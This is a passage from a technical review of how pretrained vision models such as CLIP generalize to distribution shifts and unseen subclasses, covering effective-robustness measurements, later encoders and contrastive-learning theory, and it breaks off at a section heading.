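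In simulations with a fixed rate of label noise, ID accuracy kept rising as the training set grew, but OOD accuracy fell because there were more wrong labels to memorise. It is uncertain how far this applies to pretraining on noisy web captions, since a noise probability of 0.5 is extreme and the full reversal needed a perfect fit to the wrong labels. It is a more immediate concern for fine-tuning, where the labelled set is often small enough for a large network to memorise.

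## Zero-shot CLIP against the ImageNet trend

Pretraining on ImageNet mostly moved models along the trend line, with a few exceptions, but zero-shot CLIP was far above it. Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that, compared with models trained on ImageNet, CLIP cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on seven shifted test sets by up to 75%. None of the seven was built to hold out subclasses, so the result is only indirect evidence about accuracy on unseen subclasses.

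### The seven test sets

The seven tests come from the 2020 study by Taori and colleagues that introduced effective robustness. They all contain new pictures rather than altered copies of old ones, which is usually called natural distribution shift. Taori and colleagues separated tests with new pictures from tests with altered ones because methods that helped with altered pictures often gave no consistent benefit on new ones.

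ImageNet-V2, the re-collected test set, differs least from the original ImageNet. Two other test sets change the style of the images. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 black-and-white drawings covering all 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions from 200 classes, according to *MINT* (2025).

ObjectNet and ImageNet-A change how the objects look in photographs. ObjectNet has about 50,000 photos of objects in odd poses, from odd angles and against varied backgrounds. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports that 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes overlap with ImageNet. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, selected because standard models got them wrong. Both datasets are closer to the subclass problem than the drawings are, because an oddly placed chair, like an unfamiliar breed of dog, has a familiar label and an unfamiliar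 look. However, neither tests unseen subclasses directly, since an ordinary chair seen from a strange angle is not a new kind of chair.

The last two, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, consist of video frames, and their labels are superclasses of ImageNet's classes.

### The scores of 2021

The best CLIP model and ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet network, both score 76.2% on ImageNet, so they are convenient to compare. The ResNet-101 figures below come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), and the rest come from Radford and colleagues. The linear probe column shows results for the same CLIP model with a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. Noisy Student, the strongest ImageNet model in the comparison, was also trained on a very large set of extra images. Each of the two video rows averages the scores from the two standard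 scoring methods.

| Test set | Main change | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, linear probe | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | none | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-V2 | re-collected | 64.3% | 70.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| ObjectNet | appearance | 32.6% | 72.3% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| ImageNet-A | appearance | 2.7% | 77.2% | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| YouTube-BB | video, superclasses | 53.1% | 91.9% | 65.9% | 65.6% |
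| ImageNet-Vid | video, superclasses | 62.8% | 92.3% | 83.2% | 85.1% |
| ImageNet-R | style | 37.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | style | 25.2% | 60.2% | 57.4% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the seven shifts, ResNet-101 scores about 40% and zero-shot CLIP about 79%. (CLIP's scores on some shifted sets are above its ImageNet score because those sets have fewer classes to confuse. For this reason Radford and colleagues measured each gap against ImageNet accuracy on the matching classes.)

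Some of the contrast comes from how the tests were made. ResNet-101 gets almost nothing right on ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that similar networks misclassified. Noisy Student beat zero-shot CLIP on both ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. On ObjectNet, CLIP led Noisy Student by less than 4 points, although Noisy Student's ImageNet accuracy was 12 points higher.

Pairing models by architecture gives a less flattering picture of CLIP. Wang and colleagues compared a zero-shot CLIP model and a standard ImageNet classifier that both use ViT-B/16, a common transformer network for images. CLIP was 27 points better on ImageNet-R and 10 points better on ImageNet-Sketch. On ObjectNet it was about 2 points better, and on ImageNet-A and the two video sets it was 1 or 2 points worse. Its ImageNet accuracy was far lower, 66.9% against 84.2%, so it still had plenty of effective robustness. But in plain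 accuracy its advantage was almost entirely in style, which is the kind of change least like a new subclass. (An ImageNet score of 84.2% is high for this architecture, so the standard model may well have had extra training data too.)

### Naming the superclass

YouTube-BB poses a problem quite close to the subclass problem. It has a "person" label, but ImageNet has no "person" class. Taori and colleagues therefore pooled each ImageNet model's predictions for the ImageNet classes that fall under the label (baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver). Any other kind of person in the videos is in effect an unseen subclass.

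CLIP doesn't need to pool ImageNet's classes, because it can take "person" as a class name. Radford and colleagues found that using each dataset's own class names instead of pooling raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, nearly all of it from a few datasets. On YouTube-BB, zero-shot CLIP and CLIP with a linear probe trained on ImageNet did not differ significantly in accuracy when both pooled ImageNet's classes. The probe scored 65.9%, so the pooled zero-shot score must have been close to that. Using the dataset's own class names raised it to 91.9%.

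When CLIP had to identify the superclass through a few of its subclasses, it did about as well as Noisy Student, so most of its lead on this test came from being given the superclass's name. That advantage is useful to anyone who can name the superclass. However, the pretraining data surely included many people who were neither bridegrooms nor scuba divers. For people, at least, this is the easy case, in which the unseen subclass is missing only from the task's labels.

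### What ImageNet training did to CLIP

Radford and colleagues had a reason to expect a zero-shot model to be more robust. A model can't pick up patterns that hold only in ImageNet if it never trains on ImageNet. (It can still use misleading patterns that the web and the test set share, as they point out.)

Training the linear probe raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the seven shifted sets. Only ImageNet-V2 improved noticeably. With the same class names in both versions, accuracy fell by 4.7 points on the renditions of ImageNet-R and 2.8 on the sketches. On the two sets that change how objects look, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, it fell by 3.8 and 1.9 points.

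Radford and colleagues also trained probes on 1, 2, 4 and up to 128 labelled images per class. Effective robustness shrank as the number of images grew, and was mostly gone with the full training set. A probe trained on 16 images per class matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but did worse under shift, so higher ImageNet accuracy alone does not explain the loss. Radford and colleagues said they had no confident explanation. They trained only a new final layer and kept CLIP's other weights fixed.

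### A line that favours the outsider

ResNet-101 was trained on ImageNet, but CLIP was trained on other images, so ImageNet is a mild distribution shift for CLIP. CLIP's ImageNet accuracy therefore probably understates its accuracy on images like those it was trained on. If so, the ImageNet trend line predicts too low an OOD accuracy for CLIP, and CLIP appears robust when it beats that prediction.

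In 2023, Shi and colleagues compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned photos, using ImageNet-V2 as the OOD test for both. To make an ID test for the YFCC models, they matched YFCC captions to ImageNet class names and held out a balanced set of the matching pictures. When they plotted OOD accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models. When they plotted it against YFCC accuracy, the ImageNet models mostly lay above the YFCC models. Each group looked more robust when the ID test came from the other group's data.

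Their remedy is to use both ID tests at once. If $x$ is accuracy on the first and $y$ accuracy on the second, the predicted OOD accuracy $\beta(x,y)$ is given by

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y)=w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x)+w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y)+b,$$

which describes a plane where there used to be a line. Effective robustness is again the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted one.

A made-up example shows what the plane corrects. Let $w_x=w_y=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$. One model scores 75% on ImageNet and 50% on YFCC, and another scores 50% and 75%. Suppose both score 51% OOD, as the plane predicts. Measured against ImageNet accuracy alone, the first model loses 24 points and the second loses none. Measured against YFCC accuracy alone, the losses are reversed. Neither model has any effective robustness, because both match the plane's prediction.

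To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of ImageNet and YFCC, and on mixtures of the two. They repeated this with ImageNet and LAION-15M, a set of captioned web images. The table shows the LAION results. Effective robustness is in points, averaged over the 14 CLIP models trained only on LAION, and $R^2$ is calculated over all 107 models.

| OOD test set | $R^2$, line | $R^2$, plane | Effective robustness, line | Effective robustness, plane |
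|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | | | 5.96 | 0.00 |

For the YFCC models, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.77. The effective robustness of ImageNet networks on CIFAR-10.2 likewise fell from 3.9 points to 0.6 once the prediction also used ImageNet accuracy. These networks had seemed to beat the CIFAR-10 trend without any fine-tuning.

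A plane has one more parameter than a line and always fits the same models at least as well, so a better fit proves little by itself. Shi and colleagues provide stronger evidence by testing models they had not used for the fit. For LAION-trained CLIP models from the public OpenCLIP collection, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 points with the line to 2.6 with the plane, and effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3. But effective robustness was still 7.5 points on ImageNet-R and was slightly negative on ObjectNet.

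The held-out LAION test set probably also contains some drawings and paintings, since Mayilvahanan and colleagues found many of them in web collections. A model that can recognize drawings would then score higher on this supposedly familiar test, and on the plane, that skill would count as familiarity. This is defensible, since the model did learn the skill from familiar pictures. But it means a model can have an effective robustness of zero even if pretraining taught it a great deal that is useful under shift. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that the "OOD" test sets may be less foreign to a web-trained model than to a standard classifier.

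The method also requires knowing each model's training data. OpenAI never released CLIP's, so the CLIP models that started the discussion can't be placed on the plane. Evidence about them comes by analogy with open models.

Wang and colleagues removed individual test pictures that closely resembled something in YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data, and retested CLIP. Accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on a set of artificially restyled pictures. They concluded that overlap might explain part of CLIP's robustness.

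This is weaker evidence than the plane, because they measured resemblance with CLIP's own image encoder. Radford and colleagues had tried this and abandoned it because the encoder rated different flowers of the same species as almost identical. The filter may have removed other pictures of the same kinds of thing as well as copies. Copies can't explain the ObjectNet score in any case, because that dataset is newer than CLIP's training data.

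### Which accuracy matters to whom

All this may not matter to someone who only wants to sort photographs. If zero-shot CLIP gets 72% of ObjectNet right and ResNet-101 gets 33%, CLIP is the better choice for pictures like ObjectNet's, whatever either model trained on. Taori and colleagues called this improvement relative robustness, which is the difference in OOD accuracy between two models. It needs no baseline, and Shi and colleagues' objection does not apply to it.

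The line answers a different practical question. An engineer who has only ImageNet scores to go by can use it to guess how a model will do on other pictures, and needs to know that the guess will be far too low for CLIP. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, kept ImageNet as the reference for much this reason. They accepted that the differences vanish when YFCC also serves as a source, but they were studying shifts away from ImageNet. They measured 16 zero-shot CLIP models by effective robustness and by the share of ImageNet accuracy that survived the shift. On both measures the zero-shot models came first, the same models fine-tuned on ImageNet came next, and networks trained only on ImageNet came last, typically losing more than half their accuracy. (The share that survives depends on ImageNet accuracy too, so the second measure does not escape the objection.)

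Researchers can use the plane to check whether web pretraining produces models that generalize further beyond their own data than ordinary training does. For the models Shi and colleagues could test, it mostly doesn't. A pretrained model can thus be much better at labelling dalmatians without being any better at extending "dog" to an animal unlike those in its data. This fits the idea that pretraining works largely because its data leaves less out.

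### Turning up the shift

Each of the seven test sets has a fixed difficulty, and models may rank differently at other levels. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) therefore tested models on series of datasets with a steadily growing shift. One series added noise to handwritten digits in ten steps. Among small networks trained on clean and very slightly noisy digits, those that did best at the fourth step lost more than 10 points at the fifth, and networks that had done worse at the fourth overtook them under stronger noise.

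Li and colleagues then compared CLIP with ImageNet-pretrained networks of the same two architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They trained a linear probe on each pretrained network to distinguish 15 ImageNet bird classes, then tested it on images with increasing noise or decreasing resolution. The ImageNet networks were generally more robust than CLIP to both shifts. The difference was small at first and widened as the shift grew.

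CLIP was at a disadvantage in this experiment because the ImageNet networks had trained on exactly these bird classes. A linear probe also removes much of CLIP's robustness, as Radford and colleagues found. Still, the result shows that large-scale pretraining does not guarantee an advantage across most strengths of shift.

The digits were a fairer test, since neither kind of pretraining had concentrated on them. On clean digits, a CLIP ResNet-50 with a probe did as well as the same network trained from scratch, but it fell more than 40 points behind at the first step of noise. When Li and colleagues rotated the digits, the pretrained networks were slightly worse than the others at small and moderate angles and much better at large ones. Li and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training pictures include many rotated objects and very little pixel noise. That would be consistent with the plane,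 but they did not check the training data.

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness without a probe. Zero-shot CLIP models were less accurate than standard networks of the same architecture on artificially corrupted and restyled pictures. Written words also misled them easily. When the name of a wrong class was written across each ImageNet picture, CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 23%, while the standard ResNet-50 scored 69%.

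None of these studies varied how far the unseen subclasses were from the seen ones, as Santurkar and colleagues did for ordinary networks with BREEDS. A pretrained model with a small gap on one random split could likewise have a large gap on a split where the unseen subclasses are more distant.

### Scores since 2025

Newer encoders score higher than the 2021 CLIP model. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an image encoder from Meta that, like CLIP, learns by matching pictures with text. Its average zero-shot score on ImageNet robustness tests is 86.6%, while the 2021 CLIP model averages about 74% over the five still-image sets in the table above. The comparison is rough because the two averages may not cover the same tests.

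Captions do not seem necessary for scores at this level. DINOv3, also from Meta, learns its features from images alone. *DINOv3* (2025) reports results for a linear classifier trained on ImageNet and applied to the shifted sets. DINOv3 beat its predecessor, DINOv2, by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. It was about level with the best caption-trained encoders on the style sets. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it was slightly behind Perception Encoder and ahead of SigLIP 2, Google's counterpart to CLIP. The largest improvement was in object appearance, and it came with a classifier trained on ImageNet, the step that had lowered CLIP's accuracy in 2021. These are plain accuracies and do not show whether DINOv3 lies above any trend line.

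General multimodal models, which take images and text and answer in text, at first did poorly on this kind of task. *Large Language Models Facilitate Vision Reflection in Image Classification* (2025) cites an ImageNet accuracy of 60.6% for GPT-4V, even with all thousand class names in the prompt, compared with 74.8% for a large CLIP model. GPT-4V is several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current systems.

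*AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for current systems on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as matching shapes, completing jigsaws and folding. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the ID puzzles and 80.6% on the OOD ones, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. On the probit scale, all three models drop by nearly the same amount, between 0.54 and 0.60, even though their gaps in percentage points are 12, 15 and 23. Astra's smaller gap is therefore about what its higher ID accuracy would predict, as far as three models can show a trend. The tasks are puzzles rather than pictures of objects. The models also took them zero-shot, so the "in-distribution" puzzles were not their training data, just as ImageNet was not CLIP's.

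## How pretraining can connect an unseen subclass to its label

A collection of web pictures may contain thousands of bulldogs, but if none of them is labeled "dog", a model still has to work out which label they belong under. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) explains mathematically how pretraining can help with this. The theory covers contrastive pretraining on pictures alone, and extending it to CLIP's captions takes a further argument.

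In their example, a model first learns features from unlabelled pictures of two dog breeds, Brittanys and bulldogs, and two cat breeds, Persians and tabbies. An engineer then trains a linear classifier on those features to tell dogs from cats, using only labelled Brittanys and Persians, and tests it on bulldogs and tabbies. If the classifier does well on those breeds, the features have linear transferability.

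### Why separating the breeds is not enough

Earlier theory explained a weaker property, linear separability, which means that a linear classifier can tell the four breeds apart once it has labels for all of them.

Suppose the model represents each picture as two numbers, with Brittanys at (1, 1), Persians at (1, −1), bulldogs at (−1, 1) and tabbies at (−1, −1). A classifier trained to tell dogs from cats using only Brittanys and Persians learns to use the second number, and it gets bulldogs and tabbies right. If the bulldogs and tabbies swap positions, the four breeds are still at the corners of a square and as easy to separate as before, but the same classifier labels every bulldog a cat.

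Pretraining therefore has to arrange the breeds correctly as well as separate them. This doesn't require Bulldogs to be close to Brittanys. In the good arrangement, Bulldogs and Persians are equally far from Brittanys.

### The positive-pair graph

Contrastive learning can train a model without labels or captions by making two altered copies of each picture, for instance by cropping and recolouring it. The model learns to give these two copies, called a positive pair, similar features.

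HaoChen and colleagues define a graph in which every possible picture is a point. The link between pictures $x$ and $x'$ has weight $w(x,x')=P_+(x,x')$, the probability of sampling them as a positive pair. Most links join pictures of the same breed. But a tight crop of brown and white fur could come from a Brittany or a bulldog, so such crops link the two breeds weakly.

Expansion measures how strongly one group of pictures links to another:

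$$\phi(A,B)=\frac{w(A,B)}{w(A)}.$$

This is the share of $A$'s total link weight that goes to $B$. The theory also uses the smallest and largest shares among the individual pictures in $A$, written $\underline\phi(A,B)$ and $\bar\phi(A,B)$.

The model $f$ turns each picture into $k$ numbers. In its basic form, the spectral contrastive loss that it minimises is

$$L(f)=-2\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E\big[(f(x)^\top f(x'))^2\big],$$

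where $x$ and $x^+$ are a positive pair and $x$ and $x'$ are two pictures drawn independently. The first term rewards similar features for positive pairs. The second penalises similarity between random pictures, which stops the model from giving every picture the same features. (The main theorem uses a generalised version with an adjustable weight on this safeguard.) The best $f$ makes the inner products of the features match the normalised link weights as closely as $k$ numbers per picture allow. The features can therefore record the weak links between breeds as well as the strong links within them.

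### The relative expansion condition

The theory assumes that each picture sends at most a small share $\alpha$ of its link weight outside its own breed. Write $S_i$ for the labelled breed with label $i$ and $T_i$ for the unlabelled one. The relative expansion condition is then

$$\rho=\min_i\underline\phi(T_i,S_i)\ \ge\ c\cdot\max_{i\ne j}\bar\phi(T_i,S_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho\ge c\,\alpha^2,$$

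and $c=8$ is large enough for the proof. Roughly, every bulldog picture must link at least eight times as strongly to Brittanys as any bulldog picture does to Persians, and tabbies must likewise favour Persians over Brittanys.

A small made-up graph shows how the condition works. Suppose every bulldog picture has these links, and the other three breeds follow the same pattern:

| Links from a bulldog picture to | Share of weight |
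|---|---|
| other bulldogs | 0.973 |
| Brittanys | 0.020 |
| tabbies | 0.005 |
| Persians | 0.002 |

The links outside the breed add up to 0.027, so $\alpha=0.03$ is a valid limit. Eight times the Persian link is 0.016, and eight times $\alpha^2$ is 0.0072. Both are below the Brittany link of 0.020, so the condition holds. If the Persian link rises to 0.005, the outside total is 0.030, which is still within the limit, but eight times the Persian link is 0.040, which is above 0.020, so the guarantee no longer applies. This doesn't mean the classifier fails, since Bulldogs still link four times as strongly to Brittanys as to Persians.

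The condition doesn't compare Brittanys with Persians, so it can hold even if Brittanys resemble Persians more than they resemble bulldogs. An earlier theory of a different method required links within a label to be stronger than links between labels. HaoChen and colleagues argue that this rules out cases that work in practice. For example, given photos and sketches of dogs and cats, a model can learn to tell dogs from cats in photos and transfer this to sketches, or learn to tell photos from sketches using dogs and transfer this to cats. The new condition can hold for both tasks, but the older one can't.

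### From the graph to a classifier

HaoChen and colleagues build their linear classifier by averaging, without the usual training. For each label $i$ they compute $b_i$, the average of the features over labelled pictures, with pictures of other labels counted as zero. They also compute the matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb E[f(x)f(x)^\top]$ from unlabelled pictures. The predicted label is

$$g_t(x)=\arg\max_i\ \langle f(x),\ \Sigma^{t-1}b_i\rangle,\qquad t=1,2,\dots$$

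With $t=1$, the classifier picks the label whose average is most similar to the picture. Larger values of $t$ give more weight to directions in which the features vary a lot, and these directions tend to be more reliable.

There is also a way to read $t$ off the graph. Imagine a walk that starts at a bulldog picture and takes $t$ steps, choosing each link with probability proportional to its weight. When all pictures are equally likely, the score for "dog" is approximately the probability that the walk ends at a Brittany, and the score for "cat" is the probability that it ends at a Persian. In the small graph, these are:

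| Steps | Walk ends at a Brittany | Walk ends at a Persian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 30.7% | 18.8% |
| 300 | 25.4% | 24.6% |

Taking more steps reduces the error from describing the graph with only $k$ numbers per picture. But after too many steps, the walk's position hardly depends on where it started, so the scores are nearly equal.

This also shows why the classifier can still be correct when the condition fails. If the Persian link were 0.005 and the features reproduced the graph exactly, a one-step classifier would compare 0.020 with 0.005 and still answer "dog".

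### How much the theorem guarantees

For $r$ labels and any $t$ between 1 and $\rho/(8\alpha^2)$, the error on the unlabelled breeds satisfies

$$\text{error}\ \lesssim\ \frac{r}{\alpha^2\lambda^2}\,e^{-t\lambda/2}.$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The value of $\lambda$ is between 0 and 2 and depends on the graph. It is large unless the graph splits into loosely connected pieces that far outnumber those the features can represent. The error bound shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows, up to the limit on $t$.

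In the small graph, that limit is $0.02/0.0072\approx 2.8$, so $t$ can only be 1 or 2. Even with $\lambda=2$, the bound at $t=2$ is about 75 before multiplying by the hidden constant. An error rate can't exceed 1, so unless the constant is tiny, the bound is useless for this graph, even though the graph meets the theorem's condition.

Fainter links give a better bound because the walk can take many more steps before it leaves the right breeds. With $\alpha=0.001$, $\rho=0.0007$ and $\lambda=0.5$, the limit on $t$ is 87 and the bound is about 0.003. But the bound assumes that the model has learned from the whole distribution of possible pictures. HaoChen and colleagues say that the result extends to finite samples, but a real training set may contain very few of the pictures that create such faint links.

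A second theorem requires bulldogs to link to Brittanys more strongly only on average, not for every picture, but it also requires each breed to be well connected internally. Otherwise some bulldogs could have no links to the rest of the graph, and no classifier trained on the labelled breeds could be relied on to classify them.

### A case where the transfer provably fails

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) analyses a simpler graph that can be solved exactly. Its four points are clock sketches, clock photos, butterfly sketches and butterfly photos, and the model has three features. The best features are the three strongest patterns in the graph, each of which assigns a plus or a minus to every point.

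The same calculation works for the four breeds. In the last column, the links are swapped, so bulldogs link to Persians with weight 0.020 and to Brittanys with weight 0.002.

| Brittany | Persian | Bulldog | Tabby | Pattern separates | Strength | Strength, links exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | nothing | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| + | − | + | − | dogs from cats | 0.986 | 0.950 |
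| + | + | − | − | labelled from unlabelled breeds | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| + | − | − | + | neither | 0.950 | 0.986 |

With the original links, the model drops the fourth pattern. Only the dogs-from-cats pattern then differs between Brittanys and Persians, so the classifier uses it and labels the new breeds correctly. With the links exchanged, the model drops the dogs-from-cats pattern instead, so the classifier relies on the fourth pattern and mislabels every bulldog and tabby.

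Shen and colleagues extend the positive result to many classes and to graphs with random links. Their version also requires bulldogs to link more strongly to tabbies than to Persians. This makes sense for styles, because two photos share something that a photo and a sketch don't. There is no reason to expect it when breeds are split at random, and HaoChen and colleagues' result doesn't require it.

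### Tests on held-out subclasses

Both groups tested their ideas on BREEDS. Shen and colleagues estimated the links in Living-17 by training classifiers to tell two groups of altered pictures apart, since groups that overlap more are harder to distinguish. The error was 36.6% for seen and unseen subclasses of the same superclass. For different superclasses, it was 21.4% within the same half of the split and 19.6% across the two halves. This is the order the theory requires, and the last two figures are close, as expected from a random split. The ratio of 36.6 to 19.6 is far short of eight, but the errors are only a rough proxy for link strength, and Shen and colleagues warn that they may overstate the overlap.

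For the accuracy tests, both groups pretrained on the benchmark's own images, including unlabelled ones of the target subclasses. They then trained the classifier using only source labels. The table shows accuracy on the target subclasses.

| Study | Method | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | ordinary training, no pretraining | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| Shen and colleagues | contrastive pretraining, then fine-tuning | 75.1% | 62.0% |
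| HaoChen and colleagues | contrastive pretraining, then linear probe | 54.7% | 46.4% |
| HaoChen and colleagues | same features, averaged classifier, $t=1$ | 67.4% | 62.3% |
| HaoChen and colleagues | same features, averaged classifier, $t=2$ | 72.0% | 65.1% |

In the first two rows, pretraining raised accuracy by 15 and 9 points. Stronger picture alterations alone brought ordinary training to 63.3% on Living-17 but made no real difference on Entity-30. Unlabelled pictures of the new subclasses evidently help even without web-scale data. Adding unlabelled pictures of other related subclasses raised the fine-tuned models' accuracy to 82.0% and 65.9%.

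The last three rows use the same features, so their differences come from the final layer alone. The averaged classifier with $t=1$ was less accurate than the linear probe on seen subclasses but 13 to 16 points more accurate on unseen ones. Moving along a rising trend line would have lowered both accuracies. The result also fits the finding of Santurkar and colleagues that much of the original error came from the final layer. Here, the improvement needed no labels for the target subclasses.

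To test whether the links between the source and target halves of Living-17 matter, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the halves apart. They pretrained only on the pictures that were easiest to classify, which are the least likely to link the two. Target accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than with random subsets of the same size. Pretraining on the hardest pictures did not have this effect. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the easy pictures may differ from the others in other ways, such as variety.

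Shen and colleagues also compared the directions that linear classifiers use in the pretrained features. For the same superclass, the directions learned from seen and unseen subclasses were partly aligned, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Both were almost at right angles to the direction that separates seen from unseen subclasses, with similarities below 0.02. The second result fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because unrelated directions would also have similarities near zero.

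Ratios of the estimated links predicted how well the pretrained models transferred between picture styles, such as photos and sketches, with an $R^2$ of 0.78. However, there were only 12 pairs of styles, and the formula had two adjustable parameters. Shen and colleagues also mention that contrastive pretraining transferred poorly on the wildlife photos from automatic cameras, and suggest that weak links might explain this.

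### From altered pictures to captions

CLIP's positive pairs each consist of a picture and a text, so the graph has no direct links between pictures. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, show how to supply them. They link two pictures through the texts that could accompany both:

$$P_T(x,x')=\mathbb E_{\text{text}}\big[P(x\mid\text{text})\,P(x'\mid\text{text})\big].$$

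For a spectral version of CLIP's loss, the best picture features are provably the same, up to scaling and rotation, as those from contrastive learning on pairs of pictures linked by their captions. Earlier contrastive methods created pairs by cropping and recolouring pictures instead.

This lets us apply the relative expansion condition to captions. Suppose the four breeds are equally common and, for each breed, 90% of captions name the breed, 8% say only "dog" or "cat", and 2% say only "pet". From a bulldog picture, half of the "dog" weight and a quarter of the "pet" weight lead to Brittanys, for a total of 0.045. Only a quarter of the "pet" weight, or 0.005, leads to Persians. The ratio is nine, so the condition holds. If "pet" captions rise to 4% and breed names fall to 88%, the shares become 0.050 and 0.010, and the condition fails. Captions that name only the breed do not link different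 breeds, even if they are accurate.

Zhang and colleagues also compared CLIP with SimCLR, which learns from altered pictures, after training both on the same 15 million captioned photos. They had to use the models' own features to estimate how often the linked pictures belonged to different classes, and got 0.60 for CLIP and 0.85 for SimCLR. In another experiment, they gave SimCLR extra positive pairs by matching each picture with its nearest neighbour according to CLIP. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet rose from 61.2% to 67.4%. CLIP had learned from far more pictures than SimCLR, so the improvement doesn't come from language alone.

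Engineers train CLIP with a loss other than the spectral loss, but Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* that this loss performs a generalised form of spectral clustering on the graph of pictures and texts. Spectral clustering is a standard way to group the points of a graph.

Even so, the full chain from captions to unseen subclasses remains unproved. Zhang and colleagues' error bounds don't cover training on some subclasses and testing on others. Their equivalence also allows the features to be rescaled, and rescaling affects the averaged classifier. Zero-shot CLIP, moreover, uses class names instead of averages of labelled pictures. Some bulldog captions probably contain the word "dog", which would connect bulldogs to the label directly rather than through Brittanys.

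### A theory of CLIP's own training

*Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) directly analyses training on pictures and captions. It focuses on misleading features, but one of its examples is close to an unseen subclass. In that example, every training picture labelled "tree" has green leaves, but the test includes bare trees. Bare trees do appear in the background of training pictures of wolves.

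A classifier trained on labels has no reason to notice those trees, because they don't help it recognise wolves. It learns that trees are green. A model trained on captions can learn otherwise if some of the wolf captions mention the trees. In the simplified model of Xue and colleagues, the similarity between a picture with features $z$ and a text with features $z'$ is approximately

$$z^\top C z',$$

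where $C$ records how often each feature in a picture goes with each feature in a caption. Captions about bare trees strengthen the link between the look of a tree and the word "tree" without strengthening the link between green and "tree".

The benefit depends on how much the captions mention. In one of their settings, the misleading feature is ten times as strong as the true one, and features in the background have a third of their usual strength. A classifier trained on labels then gets at most 60% right. With captions that mention everything, contrastive training gets 100% right, provided there are more than about 3,600 classes to supply background examples. With 10,000 classes, the captions have to mention each background feature more than 36% of the time. Below that threshold, accuracy is at most 50%. (The class counts and the 36% follow from putting these strengths into their formulas.)

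A second mechanism comes from contrasting pictures of the same class. When a batch contains two pictures of cows, the model has to match each with its own caption, so it has to learn how cows differ. This only works if the captions describe the differences. Xue and colleagues trained small networks on real captioned pictures and found that replacing the captions with bare labels reduced robustness. In another experiment, removing the contrast between pictures of the same class also reduced robustness.

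These results conflict with *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), which attributes CLIP's robustness almost entirely to its training distribution and presents evidence against the contrastive loss as a cause. Xue and colleagues prove that the loss and the captions can contribute to robustness, but their proofs assume linear encoders, a simplified loss and artificial data. In their main comparison on real images, the caption-trained models were more robust given their in-distribution accuracy, but their out-of-distribution accuracy was about the same as that of the label-trained models. The proofs therefore don't show how much these mechanisms contribute in CLIP.

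### When the subclass is missing from pretraining too

HaoChen and colleagues assume that pretraining includes unlabelled pictures of the target subclasses, so their theorem covers bulldogs that appear in the pretraining data but not in the task's labelled data. If the pretraining data contain no bulldogs either, the training graph has no bulldog points, and the loss doesn't determine what features a bulldog should get. A real network will still produce features for it, perhaps quite good ones, depending on how it extends what it learned from other animals.

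Xue and colleagues' bare-tree example relaxes this requirement only a little, since the trees still have to appear somewhere in the data and in the captions. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) identifies a main limitation of earlier theory, which assumes that later tasks draw on the same classes as pretraining. Its analysis allows new and expanded sets of labels, and adds an error term that depends on how far the average features of the new classes are from those of the pretraining classes. However, an unseen breed lacks the labelled examples that normally come with a new label.

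## Fine-tuning on some subclasses and testing on others

Researchers can use BREEDS to test a pretrained model the same way they tested the networks of 2020. They adapt the model with labelled pictures of the source subclasses, then test it on the target subclasses. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues did this with three pretrained models in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). All three had smaller subclass gaps than a network trained from scratch, but full fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a model, lost much of the improvement.

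### Three pretrained models on two BREEDS tasks

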